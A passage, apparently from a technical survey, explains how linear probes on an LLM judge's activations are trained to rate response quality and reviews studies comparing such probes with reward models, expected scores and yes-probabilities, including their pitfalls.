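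Kwok and colleagues gained about two points over the best single criterion by averaging three. This is more direct evidence for splitting up a question, but it comes from expected scores. Averaging may help yes-probabilities more, because a single one is so often near 0 or 1. The benefit depends on the questions, though. The probabilities for five questions about factual accuracy will mostly rise and fall together, and their average will miss any quality that none of the questions covers.

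## How is a probe trained to give a rating?

Expected scores and yes-probabilities are calculated from the judge's output, so they need no training. A probe uses the judge's activations, which have no built-in scale for quality, so it needs labelled examples to learn how to turn them into a rating. However, a probe can give a rating even when the judge wouldn't have written a valid score. Girrbach and colleagues got usable ratings from probes on Prometheus-v2 7B, the judge that followed neither the prompt for expected scores nor the one for yes-probabilities.

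### From activations to a score

Training a linear probe takes seven steps:

1. Choose a judging prompt, such as a request for a score from 0 to 10, and insert each question and response into it.
2. Run the judge on the completed prompt with its weights frozen. It doesn't need to write a reply.
3. Record the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the score, at one or more layers.
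4. Standardise each number in the activation, using its mean and standard deviation over the training responses only.
5. Fit a weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum predicts the labels.
6. Repeat the fit for different layers and strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and keep the version that does best on separate validation data.
7. Test that version on responses to prompts that were in neither the training data nor the validation data.

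The score is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

where z₁ to z_d are the standardised numbers, w₁ to w_d are their weights and b is the constant. Without standardisation, the penalty would fall unevenly, because a number that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect.

In this invented example, the activation has only two numbers.

| Response | Activation | Standardised | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
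| A | 12, 0.5 | 1, 1 | Good |
| B | 12, 0.3 | 1, −1 | Good |
| C | 8, 0.5 | −1, 1 | Bad |
| D | 8, 0.3 | −1, −1 | Bad |

The second number is unrelated to the labels, so its weight is 0, and by symmetry b is 0 too. The first weight, w₁, depends on the penalty. If the fit minimises the average cross-entropy loss (defined below) plus (λ/2) × Σwᵢ², then w₁ is 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. With no penalty, increasing w₁ always lowers the loss, so it grows without limit. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a probe can often separate all its training examples by using chance patterns in those numbers. The penalty limits how much the probe relies on such patterns.

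With λ = 0.1, a new response with the activation (11, 0.45) has standardised values of 0.5 and 0.5, so its score is 1.63 × 0.5, or 0.82.

### A loss for each kind of label

If the labels are good (y = 1) and bad (y = 0), the usual choice is the training loss from the previous section, called cross-entropy:

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score s is the log-odds that the response is good, so a score of 0.82 gives p = 0.69. The loss is then 0.37 if the response is good and 1.18 if it is bad. Using s instead of p as the rating avoids the bunching near 0 and 1 described in the previous section.

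Graded labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, need a loss based on the error e, the predicted rating minus the label. The simplest is squared error, e². The Smooth L1 loss is e²/2 for errors smaller than 1 and |e| − 1/2 for larger ones, so one badly wrong label has less influence on the fit than it would with squared error. The probe can output 1 + 4p to keep its predictions between 1 and 5. That would give the new response a rating of 3.77, and if its label were 4.5, the Smooth L1 loss would be 0.26.

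For preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses:

L = ln(1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋)))

If the preferred response scores 0.82 and the rejected one −0.50, the loss is 0.24. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so it trains the probe to rank responses to the same prompt but not to measure their absolute quality.

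Training a probe on answers labeled good or bad doesn't require pairs, and the labels set an absolute level for its ratings. However, labels taken from preference pairs can be misleading when comparing answers to different prompts, because the preferred answer to a hard question may be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one.

### The recipe of Girrbach and colleagues

Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on single responses with cross-entropy loss and obtained the labels in two ways. For one set, they took responses that GPT-4 had rated in the Tülu Preference Mixture and labelled each preferred response good and each rejected one bad.

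The other set needed no ratings. Six models answered about 260,000 Tülu prompts, and each answer's label depended only on which model wrote it. Answers from GPT-OSS 120B, EXAONE 3.5 and GLM-4 9B counted as good, and those from Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and AFM-4.5B counted as bad.

They tried four judging prompts: one asking for a score from 0 to 10, one asking whether the response was good, one asking for separate scores on four criteria, and the Prometheus prompt from their tests of written ratings. They also compared linear probes with small neural networks and a new "orthogonal" probe. The orthogonal probe computes linear scores along several directions at right angles to each other, then averages them, giving higher scores more weight. They designed it this way because information about quality might be spread over several directions, but it had no advantage over the other probes.

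Results varied considerably between training runs, though less when the strong and weak models were further apart in quality. A linear probe with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty on its weights has only one best solution, so two complete fits to the same data should agree. The variation therefore probably came from different training samples or from stopping training early. Training several probes is a good way to check how much ratings from this method differ.

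### How a probe differs from a reward model

A reward model also turns a question and a response into a single number. It is usually a language model with a new output layer for the score, and developers train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This training normally changes the rest of the network, called the backbone, as well as the output layer. Developers may update every weight or use LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network's layers.

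Training a probe doesn't change the backbone's weights, so the same model can still chat, write code or judge by other criteria. The probe relies on the judging prompt to get the backbone to assess the response. The activations need computing only once, and fitting another probe to them then takes little compute. Storing one layer's activations for 100,000 responses takes about 0.8 GB, at 4,096 numbers per activation and 16 bits per number.

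A probe can be far smaller than a retrained model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used a probe with 41 learned numbers on Mistral Small, a judge with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. They applied the model's own output step to each layer's activation to get a preference between two responses. The probe then learned one weight per layer and a constant. It takes up 164 bytes, while a fully retrained copy of the model takes up 94 GB.

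They compared such probes with retrained judges, giving both the same human-labelled pairs:

| Test | Labels | Unchanged judge | Retrained judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, all weights retrained | 3,349 | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |
| Four judges, LoRA | 256 | 55.0% | 72.4% | 63.4% |

The first result is partly due to a poor retraining run. Retraining lowered the judge's accuracy on safety questions from 71.6% to 56.9%, and Mukherjee and Sitaram had not tuned the training settings. Without the safety questions, retraining raised accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%.

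In the LoRA test, the probe scored 59.2% on safety questions, below the unchanged judge's 66.7%. LoRA's overall lead may be smaller against a stronger probe, because probes that used the activations themselves were more accurate on average than this 41-number version.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a result more favourable to probes in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. With 5,000 labelled examples, probes on Gemma 2 models of three sizes beat both LoRA and full retraining. The researchers expect retraining to outperform probes once there are enough labels, because it can change far more of the model. It is unclear how many labels that takes, since LoRA won one of these comparisons with only 256.

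### Five ratings from one pass

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a Qwen3 model as a reward model, using LoRA and 95,017 preference pairs. It then freezes the model and fits five probes that rate accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The overall score is the average of the five ratings.

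The probes are trained on 9,400 pairs of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash each scored every response from 1 to 5 on the five dimensions, using 25 written criteria, and the average of their scores is the label. Each probe outputs 1 + 4p and is trained with the Smooth L1 loss.

During rating, the model's input is only the question and the response, with no criteria or judging prompt, so all five probes can use the same activations. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead put one criterion in each prompt and fit a probe to labels from GPT-4o. Their method can take new criteria without changing the prompt format, but it needs a separate pass through the model for each criterion.

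Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the system on three public benchmarks and their own set of 1,000 response pairs from educational applications, in which teachers had chosen the better response. These are the average accuracies over the four tests, including versions with parts removed:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| Probes on the original Qwen3, without reward-model training | 64.68% | 66.00% |
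| Reward model alone, without probes | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| One probe for the average of the five labels | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| End-of-turn activation only | 65.31% | 67.68% |
| Average over the answer's tokens only | 63.95% | 65.86% |
| Last layer only | 65.18% | 67.88% |

Probes on the original Qwen3 beat the reward model by about 3.5 points at both sizes, and training the backbone first added another 1.3 to 2.1 points. The probes were trained on far fewer response pairs than the reward model, but the probes' labels were more detailed and came from much stronger models, which may explain most of their lead.

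The best existing reward model in the comparison, Skywork-8B, averaged 64.70%, and the best prompted judge, GLM5.3-flash, averaged 67.60%. Skywork-8B still led on RewardBench 2, with 71.48% to the larger system's 69.51%, and GLM5.3-flash led on RM-Bench, with 79.90% to 73.00%. The prompted judges were at a disadvantage on the educational pairs because ties and unreadable replies counted as wrong.

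The speed advantage over prompted judges is clearer. The larger system took 1,997 seconds to run all four tests on two V100 graphics cards. The same-sized Qwen3 took 15,277 seconds as a prompted judge, while the existing reward models took between 1,626 and 1,806. These times exclude training the backbone and having two large models score 20,000 responses for the training and validation data.

The five ratings overlap more than their names suggest. Wang, Wu and colleagues had a model damage 200 good responses in one dimension at a time, and people corrected the edits. Damaging a dimension lowered that dimension's rating more than any other rating. But the accuracy rating fell by only 0.15 points when the edits damaged accuracy, compared with 0.63 when they damaged clarity. The clarity edits may have been more severe, but a low accuracy rating from this system still isn't good evidence of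 a factual error.

### Probes on paired statements

Maiya and colleagues train probes on pairs of prompts that differ only in the final token, "1" or "2". Both prompts show the same two texts, such as two summaries, and ask which is better on some criterion. One prompt ends with a sentence naming Choice 1 as the better text, and the other ends by naming Choice 2. The researchers record the model's activation at the final token of each prompt.

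Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the two versions share, including the content of the summaries. The difference still includes the effect of reading "1" instead of "2", which has nothing to do with quality. To remove this effect, before taking the difference, the program averages the activations for all statements ending in "1" and subtracts that average from each of them. It does the same for statements ending in "2".

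For example, suppose a model's activations for one comparison are (4, 1) after "1" and (1, −1) after "2", and for another comparison they are (4, −1) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 0) after "1" and (1, 0) after "2". Once these averages are subtracted, the difference between the activations after "1" and after "2" is (0, 2) for the first comparison and (0, −2) for the second. The first number is now 0 in both because it only reflected the token. The second number may show which statement fits the model's view.

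If labels are available, logistic regression on these differences gives the probability that Choice 1 is better. Without labels, the program uses the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, on the assumption that most of the remaining variation comes from the model's representation of which text is better. Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of this direction means "better", so a few labelled comparisons are still useful for setting the sign.

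On MT-Bench, both versions reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8 against the majority vote of human raters. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Labels helped more with judging the quality of summaries and stories than with common-sense questions, perhaps because quality depends more on taste and the model's judgments are less likely to match the raters'.

A probe trained without labels fails if the activations vary more with something other than the model's judgment of quality. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a persona, such as a smart professor, to the prompt substantially changed the performance of such probes. The paired statements only compare two texts, so rating a single response would need a different prompt.

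### Choosing tokens, layers and labels

The last token has an advantage in theory because it is the only position where the model can use the whole prompt, including the judging question at the end. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, the end-of-turn token alone beat the average over the answer by 1.4 to 1.8 points, and combining the two was slightly better. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that averaging over all tokens worked best when small models judged solutions to maths problems, possibly because an error in the middle of a solution leaves a clear trace where it occurs but only a weak one at the end. The last token may also have done well in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* because the backbone had already been trained as a reward model, and reward models usually compute their score at the last token. Given these mixed results, it makes sense to try both the last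 token and the average.

The second half of the network is a good place to start when choosing a layer to probe. When Maiya and colleagues trained probes with labels at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, accuracy rose smoothly until 40–50% of the way through the network, then stayed about level to the end. When they trained probes without labels, accuracy jumped somewhere in the first half, and earlier in larger models. Using six layers instead of one improved *Multi-Head ProbeRM* by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. With six layers and both kinds of activation, each probe on the 8B model also had 49,152 weights to learn from 18,800 responses, which makes overfitting easy.

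Linear probes are a sensible default because they need fewer examples than deeper ones. Li and colleagues often had fewer than 100 examples per score level, and logistic regression did better than small neural networks and random forests. A deeper probe might be worth using with far more data.

Labels from a strong model are cheap and consistent, but a probe trained on them also learns that model's biases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, where DeepSeek-V3 supplied every label. Averaging labels from two models, as in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, cancels only the biases they don't share.

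Training a probe on human labels avoids teaching it a model's preferences, but human labels can be noisy. Girrbach and colleagues found that votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbot answers, were too weak a signal to be useful. Expert ratings can work better. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on expert ratings of summaries. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's written scores did. A smaller set of human ratings is valuable for the final test even when a model provides the training labels.

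### How training goes wrong

A common mistake is to split the data at random when it contains several responses to the same prompt. Responses to one prompt can then end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe can use what it learned about that prompt in the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues avoided this by grouping their data by the user's last message before splitting it, and removed any overlap with the benchmarks. Maiya and colleagues split each dataset at random. Some of those datasets include many summaries of the same article, so the reported accuracy of their probes trained with labels may be somewhat higher than it would be on new articles.

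A similar problem arises when the training and test answers come from the same models. If every answer from GPT-OSS 120B is labelled good and every answer from Llama 3.2 3B is labelled bad, a probe can succeed by recognising which model wrote the answer. Testing it on new prompts with the same two models would not expose this. A better test uses answers from models that were absent from the training data, or several answers from one model, which the probe can't tell apart by their source.

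Girrbach and colleagues' two label sets produced probes with almost the same average accuracy on ten benchmarks, so the probes trained on model identity must have learned more than how to recognise six models. But the probes trained on GPT-4's labels were better at ranking answers from 22 models to Tülu prompts on two of the three judges. With Qwen3 14B, their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with GPT-5-Mini's, compared with 0.37 for the probes trained on model identity. The researchers suggest that this is because the training prompts also came from Tülu, but both label sets used Tülu prompts, so the responses or the labelling criteria are a more likely cause.

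A probe can also learn the general style of strong models, such as longer answers with more headings and lists, and this shortcut may carry over to models outside its training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram check for it by training a classifier that uses only the length of the responses. On RewardBench 2, this classifier matched the human label in 96% of pairs, compared with 91% for their best probe. High accuracy on that benchmark therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned anything about quality.

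They also removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and formatting, before fitting the probe. On RewardBench 2, the resulting probe was still 8.6 points more accurate than one trained on randomly shuffled labels. This correction can remove information about quality, since longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete. It can also leave in the influence of features that nobody measured, such as tone.

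Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, even when the probe is useless. With 100 test pairs, a probe that guesses has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 5 points. The best of 40 such probes would have an expected accuracy of about 61% if their errors were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with every token position, prompt and penalty someone tries.

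If there are too few labels for a separate validation set, cross-validation can help. The program divides the prompts into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. Each time, it must choose the layer and calculate the means and standard deviations again, using only the four training groups. A good final check is to run the whole procedure with shuffled labels. Accuracy on balanced pairs should be close to 50%, and a clearly higher figure means information from the test data has leaked into the training.

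## Do activations hold quality information that the output leaves out?

When a probe agrees with human raters better than the judge's own score does, the judge may have assessed the text correctly in a way its score doesn't reflect. In one sense the activations must hold more information than the output, because the model computes a handful of score probabilities from thousands of numbers in its last layer. The dispute is about whether the extra information concerns quality, and whether the judge had already combined it into an assessment.

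The rival explanation is that the probe does better because it has learned from hundreds or thousands of the raters' labels, while the judge has only a prompt. Suppose the raters don't mind missing capital letters, but the judge takes off points for them because the prompt requires correct capitalisation. A probe can learn from the labels to ignore capitals, and it will then agree with the raters better than the judge does, even though the judge followed the prompt.

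A few tests help to separate these explanations:

- Fit a small model to the judge's output probabilities, using the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, the labels explain the gain.
- Train a classifier on surface features such as length and punctuation. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be relying on those features too.
- Change the activations while the judge is running. If the score stays the same, the judge wasn't using that information.

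A probe that passes the first two tests still doesn't prove that the judge had formed a better assessment than the one it gave. Suppose the activations represent one summary as a 5 for grammar and a 1 for capitalization, and another as a 3 for both. If the output is the average, both summaries get a 3, and no model fitted to the output can separate them. A probe on the activations can learn to count only grammar, as the raters do. The activations contained the grammar score, but the probe needed the raters' labels to learn that only grammar mattered.

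### Summaries rated by experts

Haldar and colleagues ran the first two tests on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote from the same 100 articles. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the label was the median of their ratings. The judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, considered one criterion at a time. Each judge's score was its expected score rounded to the nearest level.

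The main probes used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, with only a few active at once. A feature is more likely to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas a single number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things. For Gemma, the autoencoder turned 5,376 numbers into 16,384 features, about 45 of which were active for a typical summary.

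Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 training summaries to select the features that were active unusually often on either well-rated or badly rated summaries. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma and 44 to 75 for Qwen. With shuffled labels, the same rule selected only about two to six. They trained one probe per criterion and tested it on the other 320 summaries. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha. The middle column is for the control, a model of the same type trained on the same labels but given only the judge's five score probabilities.

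| Judge and criterion | Rounded expected score | Fitted score probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
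| Qwen, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The probe beat the rounded expected score in seven of the eight cases, although its lead on relevance was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma's own score was better on consistency.

The judges and experts disagreed most on fluency, where agreement was below chance for both judges. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5. Gemma matched the experts' rating on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, and when the ratings differed, the judge's was usually lower. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the judges to look for capitalisation errors and the summaries were all in lower case. Before rounding, the judges' expected scores had a weak but positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings (a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen). The judges therefore ranked the summaries somewhat correctly but rated them too low,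 which reduces alpha.

Labels can easily correct an error like that. In the control, fitting the score probabilities to the experts' ratings raised Gemma's alpha on fluency from −0.419 to 0.380, a rise equal to 82% of the probe's total gain. For Qwen the share was 71%. Most of the probe's improvement on fluency therefore came from learning how the experts use the scale. The remaining 0.178 for Gemma and 0.208 for Qwen came from something the fitted probabilities didn't provide.

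On the other three criteria, fitting the probabilities often made agreement worse, which suggests the control is weaker than it could be. One likely reason is that the fit doesn't maximise alpha. When its inputs contain little information about the rating, it predicts the most common ratings, which lowers alpha. A fairer comparison is between the probe and the best of the four ways of reading the output that Haldar and colleagues tried. The probe still scores higher in seven of eight cases, by 0.056 to 0.208.

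Surface features explain little of this. A probe trained on 13 of them, including length, punctuation and the share of words absent from the article, reached an alpha of 0.138 on coherence and zero or less on the rest.

A bigger concern is that the same articles and systems appear in both the training and the test data. On average, 80 of each system's 100 summaries were in the training set, so a probe could succeed by recognising which system wrote a summary. Haldar and colleagues calculate that the system accounts for up to 31% of the variance in the experts' ratings. Knowing only the system could therefore give a correlation of up to about 0.56 with those ratings. This would help the probe more than the control, because an activation can hold far more information about which system wrote the summary than five probabilities can.

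They reply that a probe relying on the system would predict all four criteria about equally well, whereas features chosen for one criterion always beat a pooled set. This only partly answers the objection, because the probe for each criterion could learn each system's average on that criterion.

It is also unclear what the selected features represent. Automatically written descriptions on the website Neuronpedia link about a quarter of Gemma's selected features to numbers or quantities and 15% to code or markup. Only a few descriptions mention anything like coherent text or writing style. Several mention rating scales, so some of the features may reflect the number the judge is about to write rather than an assessment missing from its output.

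However, the selected features depend on the criterion. When Haldar and colleagues selected Gemma's features separately on two halves of the training data, the two sets overlapped by 86% for the same criterion and by 62% for different criteria. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 40%.

### Small models and labels from another judge

Li and colleagues claim that even models too small to write useful ratings hold the information needed for them. They argue that evaluating a text takes less capacity than generating one. Their method, INSPECTOR, starts with Llama-3-8B's solutions to problems from three maths and science benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logicality, factuality and fluency. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then received the same rating prompts, and probes used their activations to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores.

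The probes reached an F1 score of about 80–90% when separating scores of 4 and 5 from lower ones, and about 50–60% when predicting all five levels. Written ratings from the same small models were more than 20 points worse on most tasks.

Those written ratings were a weak baseline. For logicality on the MATH benchmark, their F1 was 18% with Qwen3-0.6B and 15% with Qwen3-1.7B. These results appear to be for five levels, and the team had balanced the data, so random guessing would give about 20%. Beating ratings that are no better than guessing doesn't show whether the score probabilities contained anything useful, and Li and colleagues did not fit those probabilities to the labels.

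They did fine-tune two other models, Qwen3-0.6B and RoBERTa, an older language model, on the same labeled data. The probes did better than both. This is some evidence that the activations matter and not just the labels, though fine-tuning a whole model is difficult with fewer than 100 examples per score level.

Because one model wrote all the solutions, the probes could not succeed by recognising the writer. But the F1 scores measure agreement with DeepSeek-V3, not with people or with the answer keys, which all three benchmarks have. If DeepSeek-V3 gave a high score to a tidy but wrong solution, a probe that did the same would count as right.

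The claim about capacity is also hard to judge from this experiment. In the two-class test of fluency on MATH, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion, 96.3% to 92.7%. Judging fluency may take little capacity, or DeepSeek-V3's fluency scores may follow simple patterns in the text that almost any language model's activations would record.

### Finding wrong answers

Gulati and Wunder had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (harder competition problems). They labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the reference, so the labels don't depend on another judge's opinion. Each model then judged its own solutions. The probe's input activations and the yes-probability both came from the position in this judging step where the model was about to write "yes" or "no".

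The probe used the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Gulati and Wunder kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. They then trained five small neural networks on them and averaged the results. These are the AUROCs on the test data, including those for probes trained on the other dataset:

| Dataset and judge | Written verdict | Yes-probability | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset |
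|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| MATH, Gemma | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| MATH, Qwen | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| MATH, Llama | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The yes-probability contains much of the quality information that the written verdict leaves out. In all six cases, using it instead of the written verdict closes at least half of the gap to the probe, and for Qwen on GSM8K it closes the whole gap. An experiment that compares a probe only with written verdicts can therefore greatly overstate how much more informative the activations are than the output.

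A learned scale can't explain the rest of the gap, because rescaling the yes-probability wouldn't change its AUROC. But the probe could have learned to combine the judge's judgment with other clues. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits, reached an AUROC of 0.717 for Llama on GSM8K and 0.780 on MATH. Both are higher than the AUROC of Llama's yes-probability.

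Gulati and Wunder therefore removed the linear influence of those seven features from the activations and retrained the probe. It still beat the yes-probability on MATH for all three models and on GSM8K for Llama. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.844 for Gemma, just below the yes-probability, and 0.830 for Qwen, further below it.

They acknowledge that they didn't train a classifier on the yes-probability together with surface features and other output signals, which would be a stronger baseline. The MATH labels may also give the probe an unfair advantage. The matching rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so a probe could learn which answer formats tend to be marked wrong.

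### Why AUROC can hide the difference

People who use such scores often have time to review only the most suspicious answers. Gulati and Wunder therefore measured the share of all wrong answers that were among the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The last column below shows the largest share any method could find, which is about 5% divided by the share of answers that are wrong.

| Dataset and judge | Answers that are wrong | Found by yes-probability | Found by probe | Most possible |
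|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| MATH, Gemma | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| MATH, Qwen | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| MATH, Llama | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The probe found a larger share of the errors than the yes-probability in every case, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Gemma got 80 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong. Reviewing 66 answers would uncover 39 of those errors if the probe chose the answers and 21 if the yes-probability did. The error rate among the unreviewed answers would then be 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with the yes-probability. The gains on MATH look small partly because there was little room for improvement. Nearly every Llama answer the probe flagged was wrong.

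For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe found 9.3 points more errors although its AUROC was slightly lower. This is possible because AUROC reflects the whole ranking. If q is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average share of errors found = q/2 + (1 − q) × AUROC

where the average covers every review budget from 0% to 100%. A budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%.

Two scores can rank the same 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, in different orders and both have an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose score A puts five wrong answers at the bottom, followed by 20 correct ones, the other five wrong ones and the remaining 70 correct ones. Score B puts 10 correct answers at the bottom, followed by all 10 wrong ones and the remaining 80 correct ones. Someone who reviews the five lowest-scored answers finds five errors with score A and none with score B, but someone who reviews the lowest 20 finds five with A and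 all 10 with B.

The probe's advantage also depended on the budget. At 10%, it was ahead in all six cases, but two of the differences could be due to chance. At 20%, it had no clear lead on GSM8K for Gemma or Qwen, but it stayed ahead on MATH for all three models.

Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose which GSM8K problems should get five new attempts and a majority vote. When they chose 10% of the problems, using the probe instead of the yes-probability raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Llama and did not change it for Gemma. Accuracy depends on more than spotting wrong answers, because new attempts can also fail or replace a correct answer. Retrying every problem with Llama corrected 120 wrong answers but made 28 correct answers wrong.

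### Does the probe's advantage carry over?

A probe that detects correctness in general should also work on a different set of maths problems. Gulati and Wunder tested this by training probes on GSM8K and scoring MATH, and vice versa. In all six cases, AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than when the probe was trained on the same dataset it scored. In five of them, the transferred probe did worse than the yes-probability, which needs no training. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where the yes-probability was weak.

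The models' precision and maximum reply length changed along with the dataset. The models ran at 16-bit precision with replies of up to 2,048 tokens on GSM8K, but at 8-bit precision with up to 4,096 tokens on MATH. Any of these changes could have altered the activations, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a lead on one dataset may not hold under different conditions.

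Removing the influence of surface features made some transfers worse. When Gulati and Wunder trained this version of the probe on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, its AUROC for Llama fell to 0.448, below chance. The correction itself may have caused this, because a surface feature can affect activations differently in each dataset. Suppose a number in the activation rises by 2 for every 100 words in GSM8K solutions but by 3 in MATH solutions. Subtracting 2 for every 100 words removes the effect of length in GSM8K but leaves part of it in MATH. Because this leftover effect was absent from the training data, the probe can then score a MATH solution as more likely to be correct partly because of its length.

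### Correctness or the model's own opinion?

Probes trained on correctness may also transfer poorly because they partly detect whether the model believes its answer. Correctness and belief usually agree, so ordinary training data can't distinguish them. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about maths and film actors, then asked them whether they believed each answer was correct. To separate correctness from belief, Lu looked at correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted.

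Lu trained a simple probe on one subject by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Lu then applied it to the conflicting cases in the other subject, where the model had accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In all four models, whichever subject the probe was trained on, the accepted wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones. The AUROC for this reversed order was between 0.57 and 0.87, although the training labels recorded only correctness.

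Lu then tried to isolate correctness by comparing correct and wrong answers about which the model had the same opinion. The resulting weights ranked the conflicting answers by correctness worse than chance in all eight tests on the other subject, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44. Even on new questions from the same subject, they beat chance in only one of eight cases. Weights obtained in the same way for the model's opinion predicted that opinion in all sixteen tests.

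If the part of a probe's signal that transfers is mostly the model's opinion of its own answer, the probe mostly duplicates the yes-probability on new data. That would fit the transfer results of Gulati and Wunder, who cite Lu and say they can't tell whether their probe tracks correctness or the model's opinion. Their results on a single dataset would still stand, since the probe clearly found errors there that the yes-probability missed. Lu's evidence also comes from a deliberately unusual selection of confident mistakes and from simple averages, so a better-trained probe might separate correctness from opinion more fully.

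### Combining layers without labels

If a method needs no labels, its gains can't come from learning the raters' standard. LAGER (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the judge model unchanged and combines the score tokens' logits from several layers instead of using only the last layer's. Each earlier layer's logits come from applying the model's final output step to that layer's activation. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe LAGER as training-free and report that it improved correlation with human ratings when judges scored one response at a time.

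That is evidence that earlier layers contain something useful that the last layer's output lacks. It doesn't prove that they contain a better assessment, because combining several imperfect readings can also cancel some of their errors, as averaging over several runs does.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such benefit in their test of single-response scoring. They used two sets of 80 human-graded responses in Indian languages, with 50 judges on one and 44 on the other. None of the readings tracked the human grades. On the first set, the Spearman correlation with those grades was −0.006 for the final layer, −0.005 for the best layer and 0.017 for trained probes. On the second, the figures were 0.013, 0.003 and −0.053. These results don't refute LAGER, because LAGER combines several layers instead of choosing one, and 80 responses are very few for training a probe, compared with the 1,280 in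 the SummEval experiment.

Reading earlier layers may help only when the error arises in the last steps of the computation, for example because the score probabilities are badly calibrated. This could reconcile the findings, but it is useful as a prediction only if we can tell beforehand where the error arises.

### Changing the activations

For comparisons between two responses, Mukherjee and Sitaram propose such a check, which measures how accurately length alone predicts the human labels. Across eight benchmarks, the probe tended to improve more on the judge's verdict where length was a more accurate predictor (rank correlation 0.90). They attribute this to judges being easily misled by surface features on such benchmarks, which leaves more for a probe to recover. But the same pattern would also appear if the rival explanation were true, because labels that follow length are easy for a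 probe to learn.

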